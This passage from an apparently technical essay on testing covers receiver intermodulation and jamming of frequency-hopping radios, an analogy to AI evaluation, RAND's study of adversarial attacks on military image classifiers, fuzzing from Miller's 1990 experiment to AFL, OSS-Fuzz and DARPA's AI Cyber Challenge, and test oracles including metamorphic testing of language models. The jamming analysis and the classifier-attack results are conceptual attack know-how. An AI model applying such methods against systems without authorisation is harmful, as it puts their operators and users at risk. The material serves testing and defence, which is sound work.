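where f₀ is the frequency the receiver is listening on and f₁ and f₂ are the two interfering tones. For a receiver on 99 MHz, the tester can move f₁ through the band and set f₂ to 2f₁ − 99 each time. When f₁ is 105, for example, f₂ is 111. One sweep then covers the pairs most likely to cause trouble. Other combinations can also produce false signals, but this is the kind that engineers most often observe in receivers.

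The first term on the right of the cubing formula causes a different fault. If the strength of tone A is a, that term becomes (3/2)a² cos B, so the output at B's frequency depends on the strength of A. If B is the wanted signal and A is a powerful nearby broadcast whose strength follows an announcer's voice, the wanted signal takes on the announcer's voice too. This fault is called cross-modulation, and receivers that extract information from changes in a signal's strength have a separate test for it.

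The standard has no fixed procedure for either fault, because receivers differ too much. The manufacturer has to design a test and get the purchaser's approval. Frequency-hopping receivers are particularly hard to test, because a given pair of tones lines up with the receiver's channel only part of the time.

Testers also commonly blame the receiver for faults in their own equipment. A signal generator can produce unwanted frequencies, and the two tones can mix in a corroded connector before they reach the receiver. Switching off one generator at a time exposes some of these mistakes, since a false signal that needs both tones should disappear when either is off. This check can't rule out mixing in a connector, which also needs both tones, so testers must also measure the signals where they enter the receiver.

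### Jamming a hopping radio

A jammer is a transmitter that an adversary uses to block someone else's communication. Its operator can choose which frequencies to jam. To defend against this, the sender and receiver can use frequency hopping, in which they switch channels together in a pattern the jammer's operator doesn't know, so filling one channel with noise doesn't block the whole conversation.

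The simplest example is a radio that uses binary frequency-shift keying, which sends each bit as one of two tones, one for 0 and the other for 1. With non-coherent detection, the receiver measures the energy at both frequencies, ignoring phase, and picks the tone with more energy. It makes an error when the noise at the wrong frequency has more energy than the combined signal and noise at the right one.

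Let N be the average noise energy at each frequency and S the energy of the signal. For ordinary random noise, the energy at the wrong frequency exceeds a level y with probability exp(−y/N). The energy at the right frequency varies too, because noise adds to the signal or partly cancels it. Averaging over those variations gives

probability of error = ½ exp(−S/2N).

If there is no signal, S is zero and the probability is one half, as it should be for a guess.

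Suppose the jammer has a fixed total power. Let E be the ratio of the energy in one bit to the density of the jamming noise when the jammer spreads its power over the whole band. S/N then equals E, and the error rate is ½ exp(−E/2).

If the jammer instead puts all its power into a fraction r of the band, the noise there is 1/r times as dense. For a bit sent in that part of the band, the ratio falls from E to rE. With random hopping, a bit lands there with probability r. If other noise is negligible, bits sent elsewhere arrive correctly, so the overall error rate is

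P(r) = (r/2) exp(−rE/2).

The formula assumes that both possible tones for a bit are in the same part of the band, that the jammer can't follow the hops and that the radio has no error correction. For E = 20, it gives these results:

| Share of the band with noise | Error rate for bits sent there | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0023% | 0.0023% |
| 50% | 0.34% | 0.17% |
| 20% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
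| 10% | 18% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 45% | 0.45% |

A jammer that spreads its noise over the whole band causes about 2 errors in 100,000 bits. If it puts the same power into a tenth of the band, it causes about 2 in 100, or roughly 800 times as many. Concentrating the power further causes errors in a larger share of the bits it reaches, but it reaches too few bits to raise the overall error rate.

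The worst fraction, found by setting the derivative of P(r) to zero, is r = 2/E for any E above 2, and it gives an error rate of about 0.37/E. The ratio of this error rate to the one under whole-band noise grows as the radio gets stronger. Doubling E from 20 to 40 reduces the error rate under whole-band noise from about 2 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Against a jammer that uses the worst fraction, the same doubling only halves the error rate, from 1.8% to 0.9%.

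A tester who used only whole-band noise would therefore measure the radio's performance against that noise accurately but badly overestimate its resistance to jamming. The jammer's operator can exploit the difference with only a rough idea of E, which he needs to choose how much of the band to cover. Because the hops are random, any tenth of the band is as good as any other.

Knowing the worst case also helps the radio's designers choose a fix. They could triple the energy of each bit, which would reduce the worst-case error rate from 1.8% to 0.6%. Or they could send each bit at the original energy on three independent hops and have the receiver take a majority vote. This would use the same energy but reduce the error rate to 0.1%, because the jammer usually has to corrupt at least two of the three copies.

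The Department of Defense suggests sweeping a single interfering signal across all channels of a frequency-hopping receiver as one possible way to evaluate its resistance to jamming. If the radio can also stay on one fixed frequency, testers should evaluate that mode too. A single-signal sweep may expose a weak channel, but it does not measure the damage from a jammer that covers many channels at once.

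### How far the comparison with AI goes

Frequency sweeps and jamming are an analogy here for the logic of testing AI. They are not an established method of AI evaluation, and the jamming formula does not predict any neural network's error rate.

Some of the radio engineers' habits are still useful, such as changing the interference in known steps while keeping the rest of the test the same. If the Air Force had tested its targeting program by changing only the viewing angle, a few degrees at a time, it could have seen where accuracy fell and how suddenly.

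Measuring a threshold also provides more information than recording a pass or a fail. Hysteresis has a plausible counterpart in AI. An agent confused by a corrupted file may stay confused after it receives a clean copy, because the corrupted text is still in the conversation. To measure how much corruption an agent can withstand, a tester should begin each trial with a fresh conversation, just as a radio tester lets the device recover before raising the signal again.

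Monitoring can also interfere with a test. If a tester asks a language model to explain each step so that its errors are easier to find, the request may change the model's answers, and the test would then measure a different system from the one people will use.

The jamming example also shows why a limit on a perturbation's total size does not fully describe a test. Two perturbations with the same total power can cause very different amounts of damage, depending on how the power is distributed. Similarly, random and adversarial changes of the same size to a neural network's inputs can have very different effects. However, a jammer can choose any tenth of the band, while an attacker usually has to find a particular change that affects the network.

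The inference from tested inputs to untested ones does not carry over to software or neural networks. Ordinary software has many branches that depend on several conditions at once. For example, a program with 20 on/off settings might crash only when two particular settings are both on. Testing each setting alone takes 20 tests, all of which would pass. There are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, and usually no equivalent of f₀ = 2f₁ − f₂ for predicting which ones matter. Neural networks are non-linear by design, because a stack of purely linear layers can do no more than a single one. Their responses to two separate changes therefore don't determine their response to both together.

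Inputs to these systems also have no single axis to sweep. A tester can give a language model questions with one, two or three typing errors, but the result depends on which letters change as well as how many, so passing with two errors and with four doesn't guarantee passing with three. Images are a partial exception. Researchers can add patterns of one spatial frequency at a time and plot a classifier's errors as a Fourier heat map, but they can't infer from the map how the classifier will respond to a mixture of patterns.

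Military equipment isn't fully linear either, yet engineers still sweep it, which is a good reason to keep testing non-linear systems systematically. But the engineers choose a step size using measurements of how narrow a resonance is likely to be. AI testers generally lack similar knowledge of how small a language model's failure regions can be, and without it they have no basis for saying that the gaps between tests are small enough.

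### RAND and the Second World War

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues that the American research organisation RAND published in 2022, draws a different comparison between AI and military radio. It looks at electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the Allied and Axis powers kept introducing radio and radar systems and devices to counter them. It concludes that each side had to be quick to notice when the enemy had defeated one of its systems, take that system out of use and replace it.

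They applied this to a military AI system under attack and estimated that developing a software patch or other countermeasure would take days to weeks, installing a software update hours, and training people weeks. They gave no estimate for noticing the attack, because that depends on luck, how often people check the system's output, and statistical alerts. Noticing the attack may be the hardest stage, especially if the system is as overconfident as the Air Force's targeting program.

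Zhang and colleagues also wrote that, once people have detected an attack, it is often trivial to update an AI model against that specific example. However, an update that stops one deceptive sticker may not stop a slightly different one. Their comparison supports monitoring a system in use and preparing to replace it quickly, but it provides no evidence that a frequency sweep has an equivalent in AI. They advised the Department of Defense to fund support teams that can detect and respond to threats against AI systems.

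One experiment by Zhang and colleagues bears on how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a simple image classifier that was right 73% of the time, then altered its images to cause errors. Accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker knew everything about the classifier, and to 18% when the attacker had neither its training data nor its design and had to practise on a substitute. So an attacker with limited knowledge could still do a great deal of damage, as the jammer could. But the classifier was deliberately simple, and the attacker could change the digital images directly, which they considered a best case for the attacker.

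They judged that, outside the laboratory, attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implied. Such attacks are hard to design and carry out, and an enemy often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide something. They also found that combining different kinds of sensor can reduce the risk further. As with sending a bit on three hops, though, the extra sensors add little protection if one trick fools them all.

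## Fuzzing: malformed inputs for software

Fuzzing tests software with a large volume of inputs, because a tester can't work through the possible inputs in small steps as they could with a frequency band. The earliest fuzzers generated inputs without using feedback from earlier runs. Modern fuzzers record which parts of a program each input reaches and derive new inputs from those that reach new parts.

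### The 1990 experiment

Three teams in Miller's graduate class worked on the line noise problem, and only Fredriksen and So succeeded. They wrote fuzz, a program that produced a stream of random characters. They also wrote ptyjig, which imitated a terminal, because screen editors and similar programs need to be connected to one.

Miller and colleagues tested programs that simply read a stream of text with twelve kinds of stream. The streams contained either printable characters alone or control characters as well, with or without the null character, which marks the end of a piece of text in the C programming language. They were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 characters long. Interactive programs received up to 1,000 random lines, averaging 128 characters each. The scripts saved every input that caused a crash so the researchers could study it later.

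A program failed only if it crashed or hung. Any other ending counted as a success, even if the output was nonsense.

The researchers tested 88 programs on seven versions of Unix, but on one version they tested only csh, a program that reads and runs users' commands. The table gives the results for the other six.

| System | Programs tested | Crashed or hung | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEC VAXstation | 85 | 25 | 29.4% |
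| Sun 4 | 83 | 21 | 25.3% |
| HP Bobcat | 75 | 25 | 33.3% |
| Citrus 386 (Xenix) | 55 | 16 | 29.1% |
| IBM PS/2 (AIX) | 49 | 12 | 24.5% |
| Sequent Symmetry | 73 | 19 | 26.0% |

The failures included vi and emacs, the most popular editors of the time. IBM's AIX, a commercially tested product, did only slightly better than the other systems.

These figures give the percentage of programs that failed at least once, not the percentage of random inputs that caused a failure. A program that crashed on one stream out of twelve counts the same as one that crashed on all of them. Nobody checked the output of the programs that kept running, so the true share with faults was probably higher.

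The first journal to receive the paper rejected it. According to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing*, one reviewer suggested that Miller consider leaving computer science.

### What the crashes had in common

The researchers then traced most of the failures to their causes in the code. One of the most common was a missing check on the length of an array, a row of memory cells with a fixed size. The sorting program tsort, for example, set aside space for 50 characters for each of two words but accepted words of any length. Any characters past the 50th overwrote whatever came next in memory. After such an overwrite, a program may not crash until much later, in a different part of the code.

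The debugger adb skipped to the end of a line by reading one character at a time, and if the file ended mid-line, it kept reading forever. The equation formatter eqn was written for characters with codes below 128. Higher codes became negative numbers, which pointed outside the program's table. The unit converter, units, caught arithmetic errors, but its error handler only counted the error and then returned to the same faulty calculation, so the error recurred endlessly.

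The oddest case was in csh. When csh couldn't find a command that a user asked it to repeat, it printed an error message containing the user's text. The printing routine treated any percent sign in that text as a formatting instruction. A random input crashed csh this way, and the researchers then wrote a variant by hand that made it print an almost endless row of spaces. That variant was the only failure in the study that automatic testing didn't find.

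In most of these cases, a programmer assumed something about the input and wrote no code to check it. Hamlet and Taylor called this missing logic the most common programming mistake. Random characters violate many such assumptions at once, and the tester doesn't need to know what they are.

These faults were surprisingly common in programs that people used every day. Miller and colleagues informally surveyed the Unix users in their department, and all but one of those who replied had found bugs that they didn't report. About two-thirds of those bugs were serious. Trying another way of doing the job was usually quicker than isolating and reporting a bug. The survey was small, but it fits Woods's claim that people work around problems and so make a system look more reliable than it is.

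### A modern fuzzer step by step

The original fuzz program learned nothing from its own tests, so its millionth input was no more likely to find a bug than its first. AFL, which Michal Zalewski wrote at Google and released in 2013, uses feedback from earlier inputs to choose later ones. It is named after a breed of rabbit, the American Fuzzy Lop. *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026), another chapter of the textbook that Miller co-wrote, describes its successor, AFL++. Slightly simplified, a session goes like this:

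1. The tester compiles the program with a special compiler, which inserts a few extra instructions at each branch so that every run leaves a record of the route it took.
2. The tester supplies some sample inputs, called seeds, and the fuzzer puts them in a queue.
3. The fuzzer takes an input from the queue and trims it to the smallest size that still produces the same behaviour.
4. It makes many altered copies, or mutations, of that input.
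5. It runs the program on each copy, with a time limit to catch hangs.
6. If a copy causes a new kind of crash or hang, the fuzzer saves it for the tester.
7. If a copy takes the program along a branch that no earlier input took, the fuzzer adds it to the queue.
8. The fuzzer returns to step 3 and continues until the tester stops it.

The key step is step 7, which keeps any input that reaches new code, even if it doesn't crash anything, because mutating that input may reach still more code. AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* describes this step in much the same way.

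The mutations in step 4 are mostly simple. AFL++ flips between one and four bits, adds or subtracts a number up to 35, or replaces part of the input with a value that often causes trouble, such as −1 or 32,767, the largest number a signed two-byte integer can hold. It then applies several of these changes at once in random places. Finally, it duplicates or deletes stretches of the input or splices two inputs together.

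To record a run, the fuzzer divides the program into blocks, which are stretches of code with no branches, and counts each jump from one block to another. Suppose a program goes through blocks A, B and C three times and then finishes with D and E. The record is A→B three times, B→C three times, C→A twice, and C→D and D→E once each. The record uses the same amount of memory however long the program runs.

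Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury explain in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* that AFL also treats some changes in the number of times an input takes a jump as new behaviour. It groups these counts into ranges that double in size: 1, 2 to 3, 4 to 7 and so on. An input that takes a jump twice counts as new if earlier inputs took it only once, but an input that takes it 102 times instead of 101 does not. Without this grouping, every extra trip around a loop would add another input to the queue.

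Even with feedback, most inputs follow the same few paths. In an example from the same paper, 90% of the mutations of a valid image might end up in the code that rejects invalid images, compared with 99.999% of the mutations of an invalid image. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury therefore modified AFL to spend fewer tests on inputs that follow common paths and more on inputs that follow rare ones. In 24-hour trials, their version found six previously unreported vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL missed in all eight of its runs.

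### Guessing four bytes

A small example shows how much the feedback is worth. Suppose a program crashes only if its input is exactly the four characters "bad!". Each byte has 256 possible values, so the number of possible four-byte inputs is

256⁴ = 4,294,967,296.

Blind random guessing therefore needs about 4.3 billion tries on average. At 1,000 tries a second, that takes about 50 days.

Now suppose the program checks one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. Any input that begins with "b" gets one branch further than the others, so a fuzzer with feedback keeps it and only has to find the second character. If the fuzzer tries every value for the first byte, then every value for the second and so on, it needs at most

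4 × 256 = 1,024 tries,

or about one second. For a check of n bytes, blind guessing takes 256ⁿ tries on average, while guessing with feedback takes at most 256 × n.

Real fuzzers are less tidy because they also choose at random which byte to change. The chance of picking the right byte and giving it the right value is 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024. If the fuzzer always worked from its best input so far, it would need an average of 1,024 tries per character, or 4,096 in all. If it instead chose equally among all the inputs it had saved, its progress would slow as the queue grew, and it would need

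1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240 tries.

The SWEN90006 university course notes *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing* similarly put the number of tries in the thousands. At 1,000 tries a second, 10,240 tries take about ten seconds.

The advantage disappears if the program compares all four bytes in a single instruction. An input with three correct bytes then leaves the same record as one with none, and the fuzzer again needs 4.3 billion tries. Testers can avoid this by compiling the program so that it compares one byte at a time, or by giving the fuzzer a dictionary of constants from the source code.

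### Why the best inputs are almost valid

Most programs check an input's format, then interpret it, then act on it. Random bytes rarely get past the first stage. If a database accepts only commands that begin with the word "select", a random string has about a 1 in 281 trillion chance of beginning correctly. Testers who use only random bytes will mostly find bugs in the code that rejects bad input.

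An almost valid input can pass a program's early checks and then break an assumption deeper in the program. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* gives the example of a database query with correct keywords in the correct order but random characters in place of names and values. Fully valid inputs also get through every stage, but designers test those themselves.

One way to produce such inputs is to write a grammar, a set of rules for building valid inputs. A grammar for simple sums might define a sum as a number, two sums joined by a plus sign, or a sum in brackets. The generator starts with "sum" and replaces each "sum" with one of these options at random until only numbers and symbols are left, which might produce (3 + 41) + 7. The tester can then have the generator use a 400-digit number or leave out a closing bracket.

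Someone has to write a grammar for every input format, which takes time. The grammar also reflects its writer's idea of the format, so it may leave out the same odd cases that the program's designers forgot. Mutating real files takes less work and gives some of the same benefit, since a photograph with three changed bytes is still mostly a valid photograph.

### Ballista and penetration testing

Ballista, a project that began at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, tested operating systems with unexpected inputs but relied much less on chance. Its researchers listed test values, including exceptional ones, for each type of data. The list for files might include a file that a program has already closed. Ballista then called the operating system's functions with combinations of these values. If a function takes three values and each list has ten entries, there are only 1,000 combinations,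 so a tester can try them all.

Robustness testing calls software with values deliberately chosen to be invalid or unusual. It works well when testers know which values are likely to cause failures, and its results are easy to interpret because the tester knows exactly what was wrong with each call. Fuzzing requires less of this knowledge, but the tester often has to work out afterwards why an input caused a crash.

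Penetration testers try to break into a particular system with its owner's permission. They may exploit a flaw that a fuzzer found, but a weak password can work just as well. A fuzzer reports a crash without determining whether an intruder could exploit it.

### OSS-Fuzz

The largest public fuzzing effort is OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google launched in 2016 for open-source software. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day on 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had helped find and fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs in 1,000 projects by August 2023, and over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs by May 2025.

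US government agencies now recommend fuzzing too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology included it in its 2021 guidelines on the minimum testing that software developers should do. In its cybersecurity guidance, the Food and Drug Administration asks medical device makers for evidence of fuzz testing.

A fuzzer can't test a software library directly, because a library is a collection of functions for other programs to use. Someone has to write a harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to a particular function. The fuzzer doesn't test code that no harness calls, even if the service runs trillions of inputs.

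Google began using language models to write fuzzing harnesses in 2023. The Hacker News (2024) reported that by November 2024 these harnesses had extended testing to over 370,000 more lines of code across 272 projects and uncovered 26 vulnerabilities.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, compared several combinations of fuzzing and language models in a contest that ended in August 2025. Seven finalists built systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The final lasted about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

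The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of them and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% of the planted flaws.

These results don't show how much the language models contributed, since every team also used fuzzing. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours per harness. In three runs, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs.

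Part of the gap between the two languages comes from the inputs. Many of the Java programs required complex formats such as XML, which random mutations usually break. The Java programs also came with poorer seeds, and many of their flaws caused hangs or used up memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The C result probably makes fuzzing look better than it is, because the organisers made most of the flaws in three of the C projects easy to trigger so that they could use them to test repairs.

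The teams found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java. Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to language models, which can read the code that checks an input and then write a short script to produce one that passes. This worked even when a program first decompressed its input or compared it with a complicated text pattern that random mutations rarely match.

However, 15 of the 22 were in tasks where the teams knew which lines of code had recently changed. Starting from those lines is much easier than searching a whole program, so the contest provides less evidence about how well models search without such a hint. The teams used models from 2025, though, and current ones would probably find more.

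Reliability separated the teams more than skill at finding flaws. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits in second place. Trail of Bits and Theori, which came third, were competitive early on, but their systems stopped making progress partway through. The most likely trigger was the unexpected size of Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, whose compiled harnesses take up about a terabyte of disk space.

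### Checksums, deep states and silent errors

Many file formats include a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the file. A program repeats the calculation when it opens the file and rejects the file if the two numbers differ. With a four-byte checksum, a mutated file passes by luck about once in 4.3 billion tries. Feedback doesn't help because the program rejects a nearly correct checksum in the same way as a completely wrong one.

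Testers usually switch off the checksum check in the version they test, or have the harness recalculate the checksum after each mutation. Encryption causes a similar problem that is harder to get around. Two of DARPA's planted flaws lay behind several steps of scrambling or encryption, and neither the fuzzer nor any of the teams found them. Zhang and colleagues think the models' small errors accumulated from one step to the next.

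Some failures also depend on earlier runs. One planted flaw caused a crash only the second time an input was run. Some of the contestants' systems checked each crash by running the input once, got no crash and discarded a correct finding. Early failures can also hide later ones. In PDFBox, a Java library that reads PDF files, one harness led to six flaws that caused hangs or used up memory. Once the fuzzer had found an easy hang, it kept triggering that hang and couldn't reach the flaws beyond it. Miller and colleagues had expected something similar in 1989, when they planned to repeat their tests after each round of repairs.

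A fuzzer that looks only for crashes and hangs will miss errors that cause neither. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* notes that a Java compiler would pass such a test even if it responded to a program by printing the Gettysburg Address in Latin. Sanitizers, tools that stop a program when it misuses memory, catch some of these errors but not wrong answers.

Coverage can also mislead testers, because a line of code may work on a million inputs and fail on the next. For example, a line that divides a total by a count works until the count is zero. Once one input has reached that line, the fuzzer doesn't record reaching it again with a smaller count as progress. According to The Hacker News, Google has said of its own fuzzing service that covering a line doesn't guarantee that the function is free of bugs.

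### The cost of the next bug

Each new bug also tends to take more computing power to find than the last. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, Böhme and Falk (2020) found that doubling the number of machines lets a fuzzer find the same bugs in half the time. But finding one more bug in the original time may require twice as many machines.

Suppose a program's most common bug appears once in a million inputs, the next once in two million, the next once in four million and so on. Bug number k then takes an average of

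1,000,000 × 2^(k−1) inputs.

If a service ran 10 trillion inputs a day on this one program, it would find the 24th bug in about 20 hours on average, but the 34th would take more than two years. Doubling the number of machines would halve both times, but the service could expect to find only one more bug in any given period than before.

OSS-Fuzz's totals don't show this slowdown. They imply about 450 bugs a month up to August 2023 and about 670 a month from then until May 2025. This doesn't contradict Böhme and Falk, because their result is for one fuzzer on one unchanging program. Developers keep adding code with new bugs, and new harnesses let fuzzers reach old code for the first time.

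Some of the old flaws recently found with AI were in code of this second kind. One of the 26 vulnerabilities that Google found with model-written harnesses was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. It had probably been there for two decades. OpenSSL was already part of OSS-Fuzz, but Google said that no existing human-written harness could have exposed the flaw. In 2026, FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, from the project behind one of DARPA's finalists, reported another OpenSSL flaw, this one 25 years old, which the project found after repairing a broken harness. Running more inputs through the existing harnesses would not have exposed either flaw, because even a heavily fuzzed project can have functions that have never been properly tested.

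DARPA's finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in ten projects. All the programs in the contest were in OSS-Fuzz, but the organisers had added some to it for the contest, so not all of these flaws had survived years of fuzzing.

Google has fuzzed parts of Chrome for years and found thousands of bugs that way. In early 2026, its engineers set up an AI agent to search Chrome's code for vulnerabilities. Paganini (2026), in *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*, reports that two releases then fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. That figure comes from Google and includes all security fixes, not just those for bugs that fuzzers had missed. The pace also may not last, because a new method finds the easiest bugs in a backlog first. Still, such a large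 jump suggests that years of fuzzing had left many flaws in place. A bug that is very hard to find with a long-running fuzzer may be easy to find with a different method, which an attacker could use.

Google still uses fuzzing alongside its AI tools. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, write that AI agents which scan code often report flaws that don't exist, and that running the best models continuously on large programs costs too much for most projects. They work on OSS-Fuzz, so they have an interest in defending it, but its reports have the practical advantage of including an input that made the program fail, which developers can run themselves.

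## How a tester decides that an output is wrong

A fuzzer can run thousands of inputs a second, but a run is useful only if the tester can tell whether the program responded correctly. Testers call the rule for deciding this an oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. A tester can often work out the right response to an ordinary input from the specification, but a strange input may have no agreed right response because nobody considered the case.

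Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe deciding whether an output is correct as a bottleneck in testing. Researchers have worked for nearly four decades on generating inputs automatically but have paid much less attention to checking the outputs. Some programs have no known right answer even for ordinary inputs because, as the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out, people write them to find the answer.

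An oracle can raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct output, or miss a failure by accepting a wrong one. Barr and colleagues note that in general no oracle can avoid both. Oracles that assume little about a program tend to miss many failures. Adding assumptions helps catch more of them, but causes false alarms wherever an assumption is wrong.

### Crashes and sanitizers

Miller's rule that a program must not crash or hang requires almost no assumptions and works for nearly any program. It can flag a correct program as faulty, for example when a slow program exceeds the time limit for hangs. Its main weakness is that it misses errors that cause neither a crash nor a hang.

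Even errors that damage memory may not cause a crash. If tsort, the sorting program from Miller's tests, receives a word one character too long, the extra character may overwrite nothing important, and the program keeps running. A sanitizer makes such errors visible by having the compiler insert checks into the program. AddressSanitizer, the best-known sanitizer, surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden zone, so the program stops as soon as it writes the extra character.

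*RootSink* (2026) lists the errors that common sanitizers catch. AddressSanitizer also detects the use of memory a program has already released, MemorySanitizer detects the use of values the program never set, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects calculations whose results are too large to store. Each report includes the type of error and the chain of function calls that led to it. The original mistake may be elsewhere, for example in an incomplete length check earlier in the program.

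These tools seldom raise false alarms. *Tech-ASan* (2025) compared several of them on a standard collection of small programs, some with known bugs and some without. AddressSanitizer raised no false alarms on the correct programs, while FloatZone raised 120 and missed 283 bugs.

AddressSanitizer misses some real bugs, and *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes two of them. FreeType, a library that draws fonts, used a point outside the memory that belonged to a character's outline. The library had allocated more memory than it needed, so the point fell in the surplus and AddressSanitizer reported nothing. In Firefox, one part of the browser could change a piece of text while another part was reading it. A recorded run of the relevant code produced no error, because AddressSanitizer checks where a program reads and writes, not whether two parts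 of it do so at the same time.

### Comparing implementations

In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to two or more programs that should do the same job and treats any disagreement as suspect. This can catch errors that a sanitizer misses. If a Java compiler printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin without misusing memory, a sanitizer wouldn't catch the error, but comparing its output with a second compiler's would, even if the tester didn't know the correct output.

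Comparing programs that do the same job works well for strange inputs. In 2014, researchers tested several programs that check websites' security certificates. They randomly combined parts of real certificates into new ones, which they called frankencerts, and gave these to the programs. If one program accepts a certificate and another rejects it, at least one of them is probably wrong. A test that only looks for crashes would miss this kind of failure, because a program that accepts a bad certificate keeps running normally.

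A disagreement between implementations is a false alarm when the specification allows both outputs, as when two calculators round the last digit differently. The more serious problem is when implementations agree on a wrong answer, which can happen if two programmers misread the same ambiguous sentence in a standard. With three or more implementations, a tester can take a majority vote, but if two out of three share a mistake, the vote will flag the only correct program as faulty.

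Testers often use the previous version of a program as the second implementation. This shows whether an update has broken something, but it misses any bug that is in both versions.

### Relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing, which three researchers in Hong Kong proposed in 1998, needs only one implementation. The tester runs it on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs have the right relation to each other. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, illustrate this with the sine function. Since

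sin(x) = sin(180° − x),

a program must return the same value for 40° and 140°, whatever that value is.

Suppose the programmer forgot to convert degrees to radians. The program returns 0.745 for 40° and 0.980 for 140°, and the mismatch reveals the bug to a tester who knows neither true value. But a program that returns 0 for every angle passes. A further relation,

sin²(x) + sin²(90° − x) = 1,

catches that program but not one that always returns 1/√2. Each relation is a necessary property of a correct program, and a wrong program may still have all the properties the tester thought to check.

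Metamorphic relations need not come from mathematics. When Segura and colleagues searched Google for "metamorphic", Google reported about 4.2 million results, and adding the word "testing" reduced the count to 8,380. Nobody knows the correct count for either search, but a narrower search should not return more results than a broader one.

A tester can also choose a relation that is false. Segura and colleagues suggest that the shortest path between two points should have the same length in both directions. That is true on a map of footpaths but not on one with one-way streets, where a correct program would fail the test.

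Metamorphic testing suits fuzzing because, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out, a relation defined once can check millions of generated inputs. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using language models to add such relations to existing fuzzing harnesses, which would let fuzzers detect wrong answers as well as crashes.

### Steering in fog and rain

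Nobody can fully specify which grids of pixels show a cat, but a classifier's label for a photograph should stay the same when the brightness changes slightly. In *DeepTest*, an early application of this idea to neural networks, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested three networks from a self-driving contest, each of which calculated a steering angle from camera images. They changed the brightness and contrast of the images, blurred, shifted and rotated them, and added artificial fog and rain. The car should steer in roughly the same direction whatever the weather.

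"Roughly" needed a definition, since a driver can safely steer a little more or less sharply. The networks also made some errors on the original images. Tian and colleagues therefore counted a failure only when

(labelled angle − network's angle on the altered image)² > λ × M,

where M is the network's mean squared error on the original images and λ is a tolerance that the tester chooses. The number of failures depends heavily on that choice.

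| Tolerance λ | Failures in fog | Failures in rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 |

Fog causes about one and a half times as many failures as rain at the strictest tolerance in the table and about 44 times as many at the loosest, so a failure count means little without its tolerance.

With λ = 5, Tian and colleagues reported 6,339 failures across all the changes. They checked these by hand and judged only 130, or 2%, to be false alarms, though they acknowledged that such judgements are subjective. One network in fog produced 4,112 of the failures, so the total is less general than it looks. The rule also compares each output with a human-labelled angle, whereas one of the main attractions of metamorphic testing is that it can work without labels.

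Some changes to an input also change the correct output. If a tester rotates an image by 30 degrees, the correct steering angle may be different. For simple changes such as rotation and brightness, Tian and colleagues therefore counted failures only at settings where a network's average error stayed close to its error on the original images. This removes false alarms but can also hide failures. If a network steers badly in most brightened images, its average error rises and the rule excludes that level of brightness, even though brightening an image doesn't change the correct steering angle.

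### Reworded questions

A language model's answer should likewise survive a rewording of the question. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier research and tried 36 of them on three models, in 561,267 tests. In one test, GPT-4 correctly answered that one sentence left open whether a second was true, but after a paraphrase it answered that the second followed from the first. On average, the models violated the relations in 18% of tests. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so that figure is probably too high for current ones, but the oracle's errors are still instructive.

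Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand and found that 62% were real failures. If that share held for all the violations, the failure rate would be about 11% instead of 18%. This correction is rough because they sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, however many violations each had.

The most common cause of false alarms was a perturbation that changed the input too much or too little. Under one relation, misspelling a word should not have changed the answer, but the misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" Testers can reduce this problem by checking their perturbations first, as *Brittlebench* does to make sure its rewordings keep the meaning.

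Repeating the test doesn't remove these false alarms, because a garbled question is still garbled on every run. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests nine times. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 46% of the false alarms that came from bad perturbations occurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real failures.

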